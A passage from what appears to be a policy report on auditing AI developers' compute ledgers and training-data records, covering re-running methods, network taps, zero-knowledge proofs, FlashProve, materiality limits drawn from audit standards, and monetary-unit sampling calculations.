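Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, set their tolerance by experiment. They repeated a short stretch of honest training on different chips, drawn from ten Nvidia and AMD types, and compared the gradients, which determine how training adjusts each parameter. They set the tolerance at three times the largest differences they found, to leave a safety margin. In their system, the customer who ordered the training publishes the tolerance before the run starts. After the company doing the training has committed its checkpoints, public random numbers determine which intervals auditors re-run.

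Up to 0.433% of honest steps exceeded the tolerance before Su and colleagues tripled it. When they applied the tripled tolerance, which they had set using mathematics problems, to training on general instructions, 1.1% of honest intervals failed. At that rate, an auditor who re-ran 100 intervals of an honest run would have about a two in three chance of seeing at least one failure, if failures are independent. Under the OVIG system, the company loses its payment and some of its deposit if a single interval fails. That may be acceptable in a contract, but an auditor who called the record false because of one failed interval would often be wrong.

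A mismatch might come from cheating, from a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory, or from a fault in the auditor's own software. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls the difficulty of telling these causes apart the attribution problem. He wants the parties to test the system for common false alarms and agree in advance how an investigation will proceed. His design treats a missing file, or one that doesn't match its hash, as a failed check. If the file is right but the re-run gives a different answer, the parties investigate. An auditor could start by repeating the segment on another machine of the same type, because a mismatch caused by a fault in one chip should then disappear.

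None of these re-running methods has been used on a frontier model. The example model has 100 billion parameters, 25 times as many as the largest model in the table.

| Work | How it handles differences | Largest model tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Tolerance on the distance between weights | 1 billion parameters, for the memorisation test | As little as 1.3% of the training compute |
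| Srivastava and colleagues | Rounding logs that give an exact match | 117 million | 20% to 40% more time for training, 30% to 70% more for auditing |
| Su and colleagues | Tolerance on gradients | 4 billion, training only some of the parameters | 14.3% more computation, excluding the work of setting the tolerance |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Tolerance from the auditor's own training run | 500,000 | 1.5 to 2.3 times the cost of one retraining |

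The SciCheck approach looks the least practical for large models because the auditor has to train a whole reference model, which would take roughly 9 to 15 million H100-hours for the example run. But Nguyen and colleagues' experiments do show why re-running is worthwhile. None of the tests they tried on summary statistics, such as the size of each training update, could tell a fabricated run from an honest one, but re-running random segments could. The full system rejected between 0% and 4.4% of honest runs.

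### Network taps

For jobs that nobody logged, Cankaya proposes an independent record made with network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable.

A tap would hash everything that enters or leaves a group of servers and send only the hashes to the verifier. The developer would keep the traffic, or the means to reproduce it, and a list showing which ranges of hashes belong to which jobs. Later, the verifier would pick some hashes at random, and the developer would feed the corresponding data into isolated computers inside its data centre. These computers would check the data against the hashes, re-run the work and release a short verdict. The developer, the verifier and a third party would each supply a computer that they trust, and the results from all three computers would have to match before any result left the room.

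Taps could provide evidence that particular servers did the work listed in a compute ledger at the listed time. Traffic that matched no entry would suggest that the ledger omitted a job, which few other kinds of evidence can reveal. Taps would also record files as servers loaded them, so an auditor could check which datasets reached a training run, but not whether the developer had a licence for them.

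Taps can't cover servers they aren't fitted to, and they suit ordinary use of a model better than training. During training, chips exchange so much data that the taps would have to surround the whole cluster or sample its fastest links, and engineers are still testing whether such sampling is practical. Nobody has built the full system, and Cankaya presents the design as a working draft and asks readers to find its mistakes. Some of the parts are familiar, though. For example, Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 devices to copy and record traffic on its network.

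Much of the complexity comes from assuming that the developer and verifier are rival states that distrust each other's chips. An accounting firm that already reads a developer's logs under a confidentiality agreement could keep the taps and hashes but drop the isolated computers. That version should be much cheaper and seems more likely to be used first in ordinary audits.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

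A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that a training run stayed below 10^25 FLOP without showing the auditor its code, data or weights. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems, and zero-knowledge proofs were among the topics.

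Cost is the obstacle to using zero-knowledge proofs for this. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that the proofs would add about 500,000 times the cost of training. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a design that they think would add 2% to 10% to the developer's training costs, mainly because the developer would prove only randomly chosen pieces of the calculation.

The developer would first commit its code, data and starting weights, then prove that it had run one training step on data the auditor picked. During the run, its chips would hash intermediate results at every step while taps recorded the traffic between servers. The auditor could then challenge any step. The developer would re-run it and prove that a random selection of the results followed from the committed inputs.

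Each proof would also carry a running total of compute:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + f(t), where F(t) ≤ the declared limit

F(t) is the total compute used through step t, and f(t) is the compute used in that step. Once the total passed the limit, the developer could no longer produce a valid proof. A similar method could support a claim about training data, for example that a public classifier flags less than 1% of it as dangerous. The proof would show what the classifier flagged, but the auditor would still have to ask how often the classifier is wrong.

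The running total would leave out some of the compute that the law counts, because the design applies only to the pre-training of dense models in one data centre. It does not cover mixtures of experts or reinforcement learning. In the example, a developer could prove that pre-training took 9 × 10^24 FLOP without accounting for the 2 × 10^24 FLOP for synthetic data that puts the model over the EU threshold. An auditor would have to check the synthetic-data compute in other ways.

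Nobody has run the design at any scale. The overhead of repeatable training was measured on the 7-billion-parameter model, but the total overhead is an estimate for a 405-billion-parameter model. Earlier systems have proved individual training steps in simplified arithmetic. Srivastava and colleagues report that one needed 22 minutes per step for a 10-million-parameter image model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the arithmetic that chips actually do. Of the thirteen open problems they list, they rate proving the backward pass at useful scale as the riskiest, and failure there could force them to rethink the protocol. The "is possible" in their title is a forecast, since they expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months.

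### FlashProve

FlashProve, which Anthropic released on 2 November 2026, is much more developed, but it proves a narrower claim, that a particular model produced a particular reply. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights and attaches a proof to each reply, which anyone can check without seeing the weights, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

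Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the main measurements:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed on one H100 | About 110 tokens a second |
| Extra cost, compared with ordinary serving software | About 72 times per chip, or 94 times at the heaviest load |
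| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | About 19 megabytes |
| Time to check a proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |
| Preparation | About 39 minutes per model, enough for 16 million requests |

Infobae reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve would take about nine seconds at its measured speed.

The model is close to frontier size, but the test conditions were very different from normal use. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, works only with mixtures of experts, and requires the model to calculate in whole numbers and generate text without randomness. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* describes a comparison with 192 replies that the model had generated in the usual way. None matched the whole-number version's top choice at every token, although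 nobody had substituted another model. Ticong adds that Anthropic hasn't announced any use of FlashProve in its commercial Claude services.

FlashProve can't show how a model was trained or what data it learned from. Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026) suggests that auditors might use it to check commitments about computing capacity. It could help check a promise to use at least a certain amount of computing capacity on something, because each proof is evidence of work done. It is little use for checking a promised maximum, because a developer can choose not to submit proofs for the rest of its work.

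A proof might be more useful for checking a provenance record that describes some text as "generated by our own model, June 2026", because it could confirm which model wrote the text. But at 110 tokens a second, proving the trillion synthetic tokens in the example would take 2.5 million H100-hours, about 40% as many as the training run itself. The auditor would have to check only a sample, and the developer would need to have generated the text in whole-number arithmetic.

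## How large an error has to be to matter

Auditors use materiality to decide which errors in a record matter. Under the IAASB's ISAE 3000, *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, an error or omission is material if, alone or with others, it "could reasonably be expected to influence relevant decisions of intended users".

ISA 320, the standard for company accounts, has nearly the same definition but refers to economic decisions. A regulator deciding whether a model needs safety testing isn't making an economic decision, so the ISAE 3000 wording suits compute records better. However, the British edition, the Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016)* (2025), recognises that legislators and regulators may use a public body's accounts for non-economic decisions.

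Because the test depends on users, the auditor has to know who they are. ISAE 3000 lets the auditor assume that users understand the subject reasonably well, read with care and accept that some figures are uncertain. When groups of users have different needs, the auditor usually sets the limit to suit the strictest group. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025), written for sustainability reports, describes a company whose regulator would step in after ten safety incidents, while people living nearby would reconsider working there after two, so the auditor sets the limit at two. Similarly, an investor might ignore an error in a compute ledger that a regulator couldn't.

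The size at which an error matters is the same for limited and reasonable assurance, because it depends on what users need rather than on how much work the auditor does.

### The working limit

Suppose the auditor decides that an error of 4.55 million H100-hours would matter. Tests designed to catch single errors of that size could miss two errors of 3 million hours each, which total 6 million. Auditors therefore design their tests around a lower limit, called performance materiality. If this were set at 65% of the full limit, it would be about 2.96 million hours, and the tests should catch both errors.

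Auditors use their judgement to decide how much lower to go. The IAASB guide suggests 65% for a company with many sites and a history of errors, and 85% for a similar company with few sites and a clean history. *Demystifying materiality in accordance with ISSA 5000*, a case study from ACCA, an international accountants' association, uses 50% to 75%. The percentage for a developer that rents chips from five cloud providers and has lost logs before belongs near the bottom of these ranges.

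The standards differ on whether an auditor needs a working limit (performance materiality). ISA 320 requires one below the full limit, while ISAE 3000 only suggests it. ISSA 5000 requires one for figures, but the IAASB guide lets it equal the full limit when the auditor tests the whole record together, because there are no separately tested parts whose errors could add up. This would apply to software that recomputes the hours of every job in the ledger, but not to a review of job purposes that different teams carry out at each data centre.

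### Percentages in other audits

Auditors usually start from a percentage of a base figure. The table's examples for accounts come from the Financial Reporting Council, and those for sustainability reports come from ACCA. The carbon-market limits come from rules the European Union (2018) adopted for checking emissions reports, and the last line comes from the European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's budget.

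| Record | Limit | Percentage of what | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manufacturer's accounts | 5% | Profit before tax | The auditor |
| A non-profit's accounts | 1% | Total revenue or expenses | The auditor |
| Emissions in a company's sustainability report | 1% to 5% | Reported emissions | The auditor |
| Emissions of a smaller plant or airline in the EU carbon market | 5% | Reported emissions | The law |
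| Emissions of the largest plants and airlines in that market | 2% | Reported emissions | The law |
| EU spending | 2% | Money paid out | The auditor |

The common 5% limit means little without its base, so using it for compute requires deciding what it is 5% of. If a manufacturer earns a profit of €10 million on revenue of €100 million, 5% of profit is 0.5% of revenue. A compute ledger has no equivalent of profit. The fictional company in ACCA's case study emitted 500,000 tonnes directly in the latest year and measured its progress against 2.1 million tonnes in 2016. A 3% limit is 15,000 tonnes on the current figure and 63,000 on the old one. The auditor chose the current figure because that was what the company had asked it to check.

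Errors also have different consequences in carbon markets and under compute laws. In a carbon market, a company needs an allowance for every tonne it emits, so a 2% error changes its costs by roughly 2%, whatever its total emissions. Compute laws mostly use thresholds, so a small error near a threshold can decide whether a developer has to evaluate its model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Erben and colleagues list these among the duties for models above the EU's threshold.

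ISSA 5000 sets no percentage above which an error matters. ACCA expects auditors to look to financial audits for guidance in the standard's first few years because they will have few precedents. Auditors of compute records will have even fewer precedents to draw on.

### Three limits for compute

None of these standards mentions chip-hours, so an auditor would have to work out a limit for compute from the general rules. The auditor could base it on the ledger's total, on each category of use, or on how close a figure is to a legal threshold or cap. For the example fleet, which logged 91 million hours out of a capacity of 100 million, the largest of these limits is 28 times the smallest. The conversions from FLOP assume 40% utilisation.

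| Basis | Limit in H100-hours | Share of logged hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of all logged hours | 4,550,000 | 5% |
| 5% of a category that uses 4% of capacity | 200,000 | 0.2% |
| Distance to 10^25 FLOP from a run reported at 9 × 10^24 | 700,000 | 0.8% |
| Distance to 10^25 FLOP from a run reported at 2 × 10^24 | 5,600,000 | 6.2% |
| Distance to a 15% cap from a reported 13% of capacity | 2,000,000 | 2.2% |

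The simplest limit is a share of total logged hours. At 5%, the limit is 4.55 million hours, enough for a run of 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly three quarters of the size of the example run. An investor who wants to know whether the company uses about as much compute as it claims could accept an error that large, but a regulator interested in individual models could not. The limit also grows with the fleet, while legal thresholds stay fixed. If the company doubled its logged hours, 5% would be 9.1 million hours, enough for a run above the EU threshold.

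An error limit based on total compute can be larger than an entire category of use. In Dean and Larsen's example disclosure, classifiers that check for misuse take 4% of compute, or 4 million hours in this fleet. Dean and Larsen think auditing could achieve a 6% error. If they mean 6% of all compute, that is 6 million hours, more than the whole category. The 4.55 million-hour limit is also larger than the category, so the auditor could find that the classifiers never ran and still call the error immaterial.

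ISA 320 requires a smaller error limit for any class of items where smaller errors would influence users, such as research spending at a pharmaceutical company. Categories of the same kind can also have different limits. The IAASB guide describes a company in a male-dominated industry that is trying to hire more women. The company's auditor accepts a change of up to 3% in the reported share of new hires who are women, and up to 6% in the share who are men. A compute auditor could similarly be stricter about research than about customer service.

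Some errors affect two categories unequally. If staff label a million hours of capabilities research as other research, the capabilities figure in Dean and Larsen's example is about 1.5% too low, but a quarter of the 4 million hours listed as other research is mislabeled. The auditor should judge the error by the stricter of the two limits.

A percentage limit doesn't work when the reported figure is zero, because any percentage of zero is zero. For example, a developer may state, as Dean and Larsen recommend, that it did no capabilities research on other companies' computers. The auditor then needs a limit in hours, high enough that one engineer's afternoon on a rented chip doesn't make the statement materially false.

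**By distance to a rule.** If R is the reported figure and T is the threshold, the understatement that would matter, as a share of the reported figure, is:

limit = (T − R) / R

This gives 11% for the run reported at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and 400% for one reported at 2 × 10^24, because the true figure in the second case would have to be five times the reported one to reach the threshold. The standards support this approach. The IAASB guide tells auditors to consider the gap between a figure and the level that a licence or regulation allows, and ACCA repeats an example from ISSA 5000 in which an error matters because it affects whether a company owes a carbon tax.

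An error of 700,000 H100-hours, less than 1% of the ledger, would be enough to erase the 11% margin and take the run over the threshold if all of those hours belonged to that model. An auditor who used only the 5% limit could miss an error of that size.

The auditor may set a stricter error limit for a run because it is close to the threshold, but should not relax the limit because a run is far from it. If a run reported at 2 × 10^24 FLOP really used 8 × 10^24, it would still be below the threshold, but the reported figure would be useless for any other purpose. For a run that far away, the 4.55 million limit is already stricter than one based on distance, and the auditor should also set an ordinary percentage limit for each model's figure.

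The distance can also change during an audit. Suppose the auditor discovers that generating synthetic data used a further 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which the developer has to count. The corrected figure is 9.8 × 10^24, and the remaining distance is about 140,000 hours. ISA 320 requires auditors to revise the limit when they learn something that would have led them to set a different one. Here they would probably have to repeat some tests in more detail.

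A developer that reports using 13% of its compute for capabilities research, under a cap of 15%, has two percentage points to spare. The IAASB guide gives a similar example, in which a company aims for 50% recycled packaging and reports 51%. Readers mainly want to know whether the company met its goal, so the auditor works out how large an error in the underlying figures would mean that it hadn't.

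Research would reach the 15% cap if it had used 15 million hours instead of 13 million, or if the fleet's capacity were 86.7 million hours instead of 100 million. Smaller errors in both figures could have the same effect, since 14 million research hours out of a capacity of 93.3 million is also 15%. Counting the 3 million unexplained hours as research would raise its share to 16%, which is over the cap.

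If Dean and Larsen's 6% is a share of all compute, it is three times the two-point margin under the cap, so the auditor couldn't confirm that the company had kept to it. If the 6% is a share of the research figure, the claim holds.

### Errors that matter at any size

For training data, an error's size is often the wrong measure of whether it matters. The IAASB guide gives the example of deaths at a mine, where even one death in a year would probably be material and a percentage would make no sense. ISAE 3000 tells auditors to consider, among other things, whether an error affects compliance with the law, how many people it affects, and whether someone made it on purpose.

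Suppose a developer's record lists 10,000 pirated novels as licensed. At 130,000 tokens each, the novels make up less than 0.01% of a 15-trillion-token corpus, so an error limit of 5% of tokens would allow more than 500 such collections. At the rate of about $3,000 per book that Anthropic agreed to pay in its settlement, one collection would cost the developer about $30 million.

Suppose 4,000 entries have a collection date one day too early because the crawler's clock was set to the wrong time zone. Few users would change a decision because of that error. But if 12 of the sites in those entries withdrew permission to train on their text that same week, their dates determine whether the company had permission, and the auditor should treat those errors separately and as more serious. The auditor therefore has to check what each date is used for before dismissing wrong dates as a class.

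A small error in a compute ledger can also be material if it was intentional. If somebody deliberately relabeled a 10,000-hour job, the error would be about 0.01% of the example ledger, but the auditor would have reason to doubt the same team's other labels.

The Financial Reporting Council acknowledges that auditors can't practicably design tests to catch every error that might be material by its nature alone. A data auditor can at least agree with users beforehand on the most serious kinds and search the whole corpus for them, for example by comparing file hashes with those of known pirated books. A clean opinion still wouldn't guarantee that the corpus contained no such errors.

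### Small errors and errors that cancel out

An auditor keeps a running list of errors the company hasn't corrected, because several small ones can add up to a material one. In an example from the IAASB guide, a company reports waste from four sites. The limit for errors is 5,000 units overall, with a working limit of 3,000 or 4,000 for each site. The auditor finds errors of 2,550, 1,977 and 1,052 units at three of the sites. Each is within its site's limit, but they total 5,579, so the report is materially wrong.

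ISAE 3000 lets auditors leave "clearly trivial" errors off their list, meaning errors so small that even added together they couldn't matter. When in doubt, auditors have to list the error. In the earlier example, 64 chips were out for repair for a day, which made one entry 1,536 hours too high. That looks trivial against the limit of 4.55 million hours, but if the logging software never subtracts chips under repair, about 3,000 such entries would together exceed it. The auditor should therefore find out why an error happened before leaving it off the list. The auditor should also add the projected error (the estimate for entries that nobody tested) to the errors found.

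Wrong labels can cancel out, just as missing and double-counted hours can. Suppose staff labeled 4 million hours of training as customer service and 4 million hours of customer service as training. The totals for both categories would be correct, even though 8 million hours were mislabeled. Anyone who used the ledger to calculate the compute for a particular model could get a badly wrong answer. Financial auditors face the same problem when a company overstates its revenue and costs by equal amounts, which leaves the profit correct.

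Reporting both the net and the gross error makes sense. The net error shows whether a total is right, and the gross error shows how far a reader can trust the entries behind it. A company's errors may cancel out in one quarter but not in the next.

Errors can also build up over time. If a developer omitted just under 4.55 million hours from each quarterly ledger, every report would pass and 18 million hours would be missing after a year. For records that cover a continuing limit on training, the auditor should also set an annual limit on errors.

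### What a regulator will tolerate

An error is material if it would change a user's decision. A regulator also has to decide how much error to accept, which depends partly on the cost of preventing it. In debates about the EU budget, officials call the accepted level the tolerable risk of error. At some point, another euro spent on checking payments prevents less than a euro of wrong payments.

The European Court of Auditors' 2% threshold marks the level above which errors are likely to influence people who read its reports. Some spending programmes may be unable to get below 2% at a reasonable cost. For example, a grant with complicated rules may have a higher error rate than a simple payment, no matter how carefully officials check it.

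Suppose a compute auditor sets the limit at 2% of logged hours and finds that 3% are in the wrong category, while the regulator has decided to tolerate 4%. The auditor should still report a material error, and the regulator can then decide not to act on it. If the auditor raised the limit to 4%, readers couldn't tell an accurate ledger from one with errors the regulator had accepted.

A regulator that wants its tolerance to affect the opinion can write it into the criteria. ISAE 3000 gives an example in which the criteria permit an error rate of 10% and a test finds 9%. The auditor would then be checking a different claim, that no more than 10% of entries are wrong. A 9% rate is consistent with that claim but close enough to the limit that the auditor may need to do more testing.

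Choosing a tolerable level of error will be harder for compute than for public spending. A budget authority can compare the cost of checks with the money they save, since both are in euros. A regulator can find out what it costs to review another thousand jobs, but there is no agreed monetary value for the harm of missing a training run that should have triggered safety duties. The choice is therefore political, and the regulator should make it openly instead of leaving it to an accounting firm.

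### Publishing the limit beforehand

An error limit is harder to change later if the auditor publishes it before starting. An auditor who set a limit of 2% and then found errors of 3% might be tempted to decide that 5% had been reasonable, especially if the developer is paying. Publishing the limit also lets readers compare companies. ISAE 3000 assumes that users understand that an auditor works to some level of materiality, but they can hardly guess what that level is for a new kind of record.

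The main objection is that a developer could treat the limit as an allowance. If it knew the auditor would overlook anything under 4.55 million hours, it could leave a 4.5-million-hour run out of the ledger. ISAE 3000 warns that telling a company about the details and timing of tests can make them too predictable. That warning is about procedures, but a working limit similarly reveals roughly how large an error the tests could miss.

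Secrecy would give less protection than this suggests. Anyone can calculate how far a reported figure is from a published threshold, so a developer already knows how much it would have to hide. Deliberately leaving out a run is also potentially material, whatever the run's size. A stricter limit for the most important figures would be a better defence than secrecy against a 4.5-million-hour omission.

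Regulators can publish a percentage threshold without permitting errors below it, as the carbon-market rules do. The law fixes the 5% and 2% limits in advance, but the auditor may treat a smaller error as material because of its nature or circumstances. Companies must correct every misstatement the auditor reports to them, including immaterial ones. If any remain uncorrected, the European Union requires the auditor to describe them and explain why each is or isn't material.

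A compute auditor could follow the same rules and publish the overall limit, the limits for each category and the kinds of error that matter at any size. The auditor should keep the working limit and the choice of entries to test private until the audit is over. If the auditor has to change a published limit during the audit, the final report should give both figures and the reason for the change, particularly if the new limit is higher.

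## Estimating an error rate from a sample

Software can recompute every job's hours, but a person has to check each job's purpose, and a ledger of 91 million H100-hours has too many jobs to check them all. So the auditor checks a random sample, estimates the error in the whole ledger, and compares the estimate with the materiality limit, which in these examples is 5% of logged hours, or 4.55 million. The methods come from financial auditing, with chip-hours or tokens in place of money.

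### Drawing hours instead of jobs

A ledger might list tens of thousands of short experiments and a few dozen huge training runs. If the auditor gave every job the same chance of selection, the sample would be almost all experiments. Financial auditors have the same problem with invoices, and many solve it with monetary-unit sampling. They pick individual dollars at random and examine the invoice each dollar belongs to, so a $10,000 invoice is about a hundred times as likely to be chosen as a $100 one. The Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009) notes that this directs the work to larger items and can make samples smaller.

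For a compute ledger, the procedure is:

1. Number the logged hours consecutively, job by job, from 1 to 91 million.
2. Pick 150 of those numbers at random.
3. Find the job that contains each chosen hour and check that job's label.
4. Count the hour as wrong if the job's label is wrong.

Job 0814-0317, which has 147,456 hours, has about a 22% chance of being selected, while a 100-hour experiment has about a 1 in 6,000 chance. If two draws select the same job, the auditor checks it once and counts the result twice.

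Some auditors pick a random starting point and then take every 606,667th hour, which also gives 150 draws. Any job longer than that interval is certain to be in the sample. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023), which covers audits of regional and social funds, generally requires auditors who use monetary-unit sampling to check every item larger than the interval.

The same method works for training data. In the earlier example of a corpus with 200 sources, one web scrape held 2.97 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. An auditor who picked 20 sources with equal probability would have a 10% chance of including the scrape, compared with 99% for one who picked 20 tokens at random.

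The result is an error rate by hour or by token. An auditor who wants a rate by job or by source should instead take an ordinary random sample of jobs or sources.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a share p of the logged hours belongs to mislabeled jobs. One random draw misses all of them with probability 1 − p, and n draws miss them with probability (1 − p)^n. To rule out an error rate of p with 95% confidence, the auditor needs enough draws that a clean sample would have no more than a 5% chance of occurring at that rate:

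(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 2%, n is 148.3, so the auditor needs 149 draws.

| Error rate to rule out | Draws needed, if all are correct |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

The size of the ledger hardly matters. If it held a billion hours, 149 draws would still be enough.

Solving the formula for p gives the upper limit on the error rate that an error-free sample of n items supports, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If a VCAD described 30 projects, as Dean and Larsen suggest, and the auditor found every label correct, the error rate could still be as high as 9.5%. In Larsen and Dean's allocation after a slowdown, other research takes 11% of compute, or 11 million hours in the example fleet. If the 30 projects came from that category, the sample could not rule out that about a million of its hours were capabilities research. Outside experts could still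 use the descriptions to dispute individual labels, which they couldn't do with only a published percentage.

### Six errors in 150 draws

Suppose the auditor draws 150 hours from the ledger and six of them belong to wholly misclassified jobs. The projected error is 6/150, or 4%, which comes to 3.64 million hours.

Another 150 draws might have found three errors or nine, so the auditor also calculates an upper limit. This is the error rate at which a sample would contain six errors or fewer only 5% of the time. If λ is the number of errors that the auditor would expect in the sample at that rate, then:

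e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁶/6!) = 0.05

The solution is λ = 11.84, so the upper limit is 11.84/150, or about 7.9% (7.2 million hours). The Poisson distribution used here is an approximation that slightly overstates the limit. The exact binomial calculation gives 7.7%.

| Errors in 150 draws | Projected error | λ | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.00 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 4.74 | 3.2% |
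| 2 | 1.3% | 6.30 | 4.2% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 7.75 | 5.2% |
| 6 | 4.0% | 11.84 | 7.9% |

The margin of error used in opinion polls doesn't work well here. It would put the upper limit at 6.6% for six errors and at zero for a sample with no errors, even though 150 correct draws don't prove that the other hours are correct. *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing* (Berger, Chiodini and Zenga, 2020) explains that limits of this kind are unsuitable because errors in accounts are often very skewed, with many items exactly right and a few badly wrong. A compute ledger probably has the same pattern.

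European Commission guidance for auditors of EU funds distinguishes three results. If the projected error is above materiality, the record contains a material error. If both the projected error and the upper limit are below materiality, the auditor can accept the record. If only the projected error is below materiality, the auditor has to do more work. The example is in this third group, because its projected error is 4%, its upper limit is 7.9% and materiality is 5%.

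That result depends on the confidence level. The Commission's guidance is to use at least 90% confidence where a funding programme's own controls are poor, but it allows 60% where they work well. At 60% confidence, the one-sided upper limit for six errors in 150 draws is 4.9%, and the same ledger would pass. A published limit is therefore hard to interpret without its confidence level. For a developer whose controls no outsider has tested before, 95% seems the safer choice.

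A small sample can also cause a developer with acceptable records to fail. The developer passes at 95% confidence only if the 150 draws contain at most two errors. If the true error rate were 2%, well within the limit, the sample would contain three or more errors 58% of the time. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the board that oversees auditors of US public companies, calls this the risk of incorrect rejection. Incorrect rejection usually just adds work, because further tests would ordinarily lead the auditor to the right conclusion. The opposite mistake, incorrect acceptance, is worse because users then rely on a record that is materially wrong.

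### After an inconclusive result

The auditor has three choices: enlarge the sample, ask the developer to correct the ledger, or modify the opinion.

**Enlarging the sample** can require many more draws when the projected error is close to the 5% threshold. If the auditor tripled the sample to 450 draws and found 18 errors, the projected error would still be 4% and the upper limit would fall only to 5.9%. At the same error rate, it would take about 1,400 draws to bring the upper limit down to 5%. If each job takes a day to review, one person would need more than five years. The extra draws could also show that the true rate is above 5%.

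Corrections often take less work, but the developer has to correct more than the mislabeled jobs in the sample. If those jobs total 400,000 hours, correcting them would only reduce the projected error from 3.64 million hours to 3.24 million, because the sample represents a much larger number of jobs that nobody has checked.

The auditor should first look for a common cause of the errors. Perhaps four of the six draws landed in jobs that one script had labeled as customer service because their names began with "serve". The developer could find every job the script labeled, whether or not it was in the sample, and correct any wrong labels. If the auditor confirmed that the corrections were complete and right, only two of the 150 draws would still be wrong. The projected error would be 1.3% and the upper limit 4.2%, below materiality. A fresh sample would be better evidence, because the developer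 chose what to fix knowing which errors the auditor had found.

If the developer can't correct the ledger and a larger sample doesn't resolve the doubt, the auditor has to modify the opinion.

Corrections also affect which error rate to publish. A mistake that the developer found and fixed before the auditor drew the sample isn't in the audited ledger, so it doesn't count toward the rate. The European Commission similarly leaves errors out of the projected rate if the authorities had already corrected them during the period. For errors that the audit found, both the rate before correction and the rate after it are useful. The first (4% in the example) shows how well the developer keeps its records, and the second (1.3%) shows how far readers can trust the published totals. A developer that published only the second would get credit for finding errors that the auditor found.

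### Partial errors and missing evidence

Many entries are only partly wrong, so auditors calculate the share of each recorded amount that is wrong, which they call tainting. In an example from HighBond's *Calculating sample size for a monetary unit sample*, a guide to audit software, an invoice recorded at $1,000 should have been $930, so its tainting is 7%. In the earlier example with 64 chips out for repair, the hours recorded for job 0814-0317 were 1,536 too high, a tainting of about 1%.

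To project partial errors, the auditor adds up the taintings and divides by the number of draws. Suppose that four of the six bad draws landed in jobs that were wholly mislabeled, and the other two in jobs where half the hours went to another purpose. The taintings add up to 5, so the projected error is 5/150, or 3.3%. For the upper limit, auditors commonly start from the factor for a clean sample and add the increase for each error, largest first, multiplied by its tainting:

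3.00 + 1.74 + 1.56 + 1.45 + 1.40 + (0.5 × 1.36) + (0.5 × 1.33) ≈ 10.5

Dividing by 150 gives 7.0%, compared with 7.9% when all six were wholly wrong.

Sometimes the auditor can't check a draw because the developer has deleted the job's code or the engineer has left. Under the Financial Reporting Council standard, an auditor who can't apply the planned test or a suitable alternative must count the item as misstated. If three more draws in the example had no surviving evidence, the projected error would rise from 4% to 6%. The published report should show these three separately, because missing evidence doesn't mean the label was wrong.

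Developers may argue that the auditor shouldn't project an error onto the rest of the ledger because it was a one-off. The standard allows the auditor to leave an error out of the projection only in "extremely rare circumstances", after extra work has given the auditor a high degree of certainty that it doesn't affect other items. Even then, the error still counts if the developer doesn't correct it. This strictness is reasonable because almost any error can seem like a one-off once someone has explained how it happened.

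### Large mislabeled runs and missing jobs

Suppose someone has labeled a training run as customer service, and the run takes up 5% of the logged hours. The chance that at least one of 60 draws lands in it is:

1 − 0.95^60 = 95%

The chance is the same if the ledger lists the run as a thousand smaller jobs, because it depends only on their combined hours. But an auditor who sees one small job may not realise it is part of a larger run, so it helps to follow each selected job's links to the jobs before and after it.

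Smaller runs are easier to miss. The 700,000 extra hours that would take the example model over the EU threshold are only 0.8% of the ledger, so 150 independent draws would have only a 69% chance of hitting any of them, and a 95% chance would take 388 draws. It makes more sense to check every large job and every job connected with a model near a threshold, then sample the rest. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine an item individually if sampling risk isn't acceptable for it, for example because an error in that item alone could exceed the tolerable amount. The auditor then adds any errors found in those items to the error projected from the sample.

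Sampling the ledger can't find unlogged hours, because they have no entries to draw. To find them, the auditor has to sample from the fleet's total capacity of 100 million hours. If 3 million of those hours were busy but unlogged, a sample of 150 would have a 99% chance of including at least one. If every sampled hour either matched a ledger entry or was idle, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that unlogged work on the chips in the inventory took up less than about 2% of capacity.

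An entry that is far too low is nearly as hard to find as a missing one. If a job used 100,000 hours and the ledger shows 1,000, its chance of selection is based on the 1,000. Sampling from capacity solves this too, because the auditor draws from a list that includes all the hours the job actually used.

### When the checker is wrong

These calculations assume that the auditor recognises every error in the sample. Suppose reviewers notice only 80% of mislabeled jobs and never object to a correct one. If they report six errors in 150 draws, the best estimate of the true number in the sample is 7.5. The projected error rises from 4% to 5%, which is the materiality limit, and the upper limit rises to 9.9%. Checking more jobs wouldn't correct this, because the reviewers would miss a fifth of the errors in those as well. The auditor can estimate how much reviewers miss by planting known errors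 or by having a second team review the same jobs.

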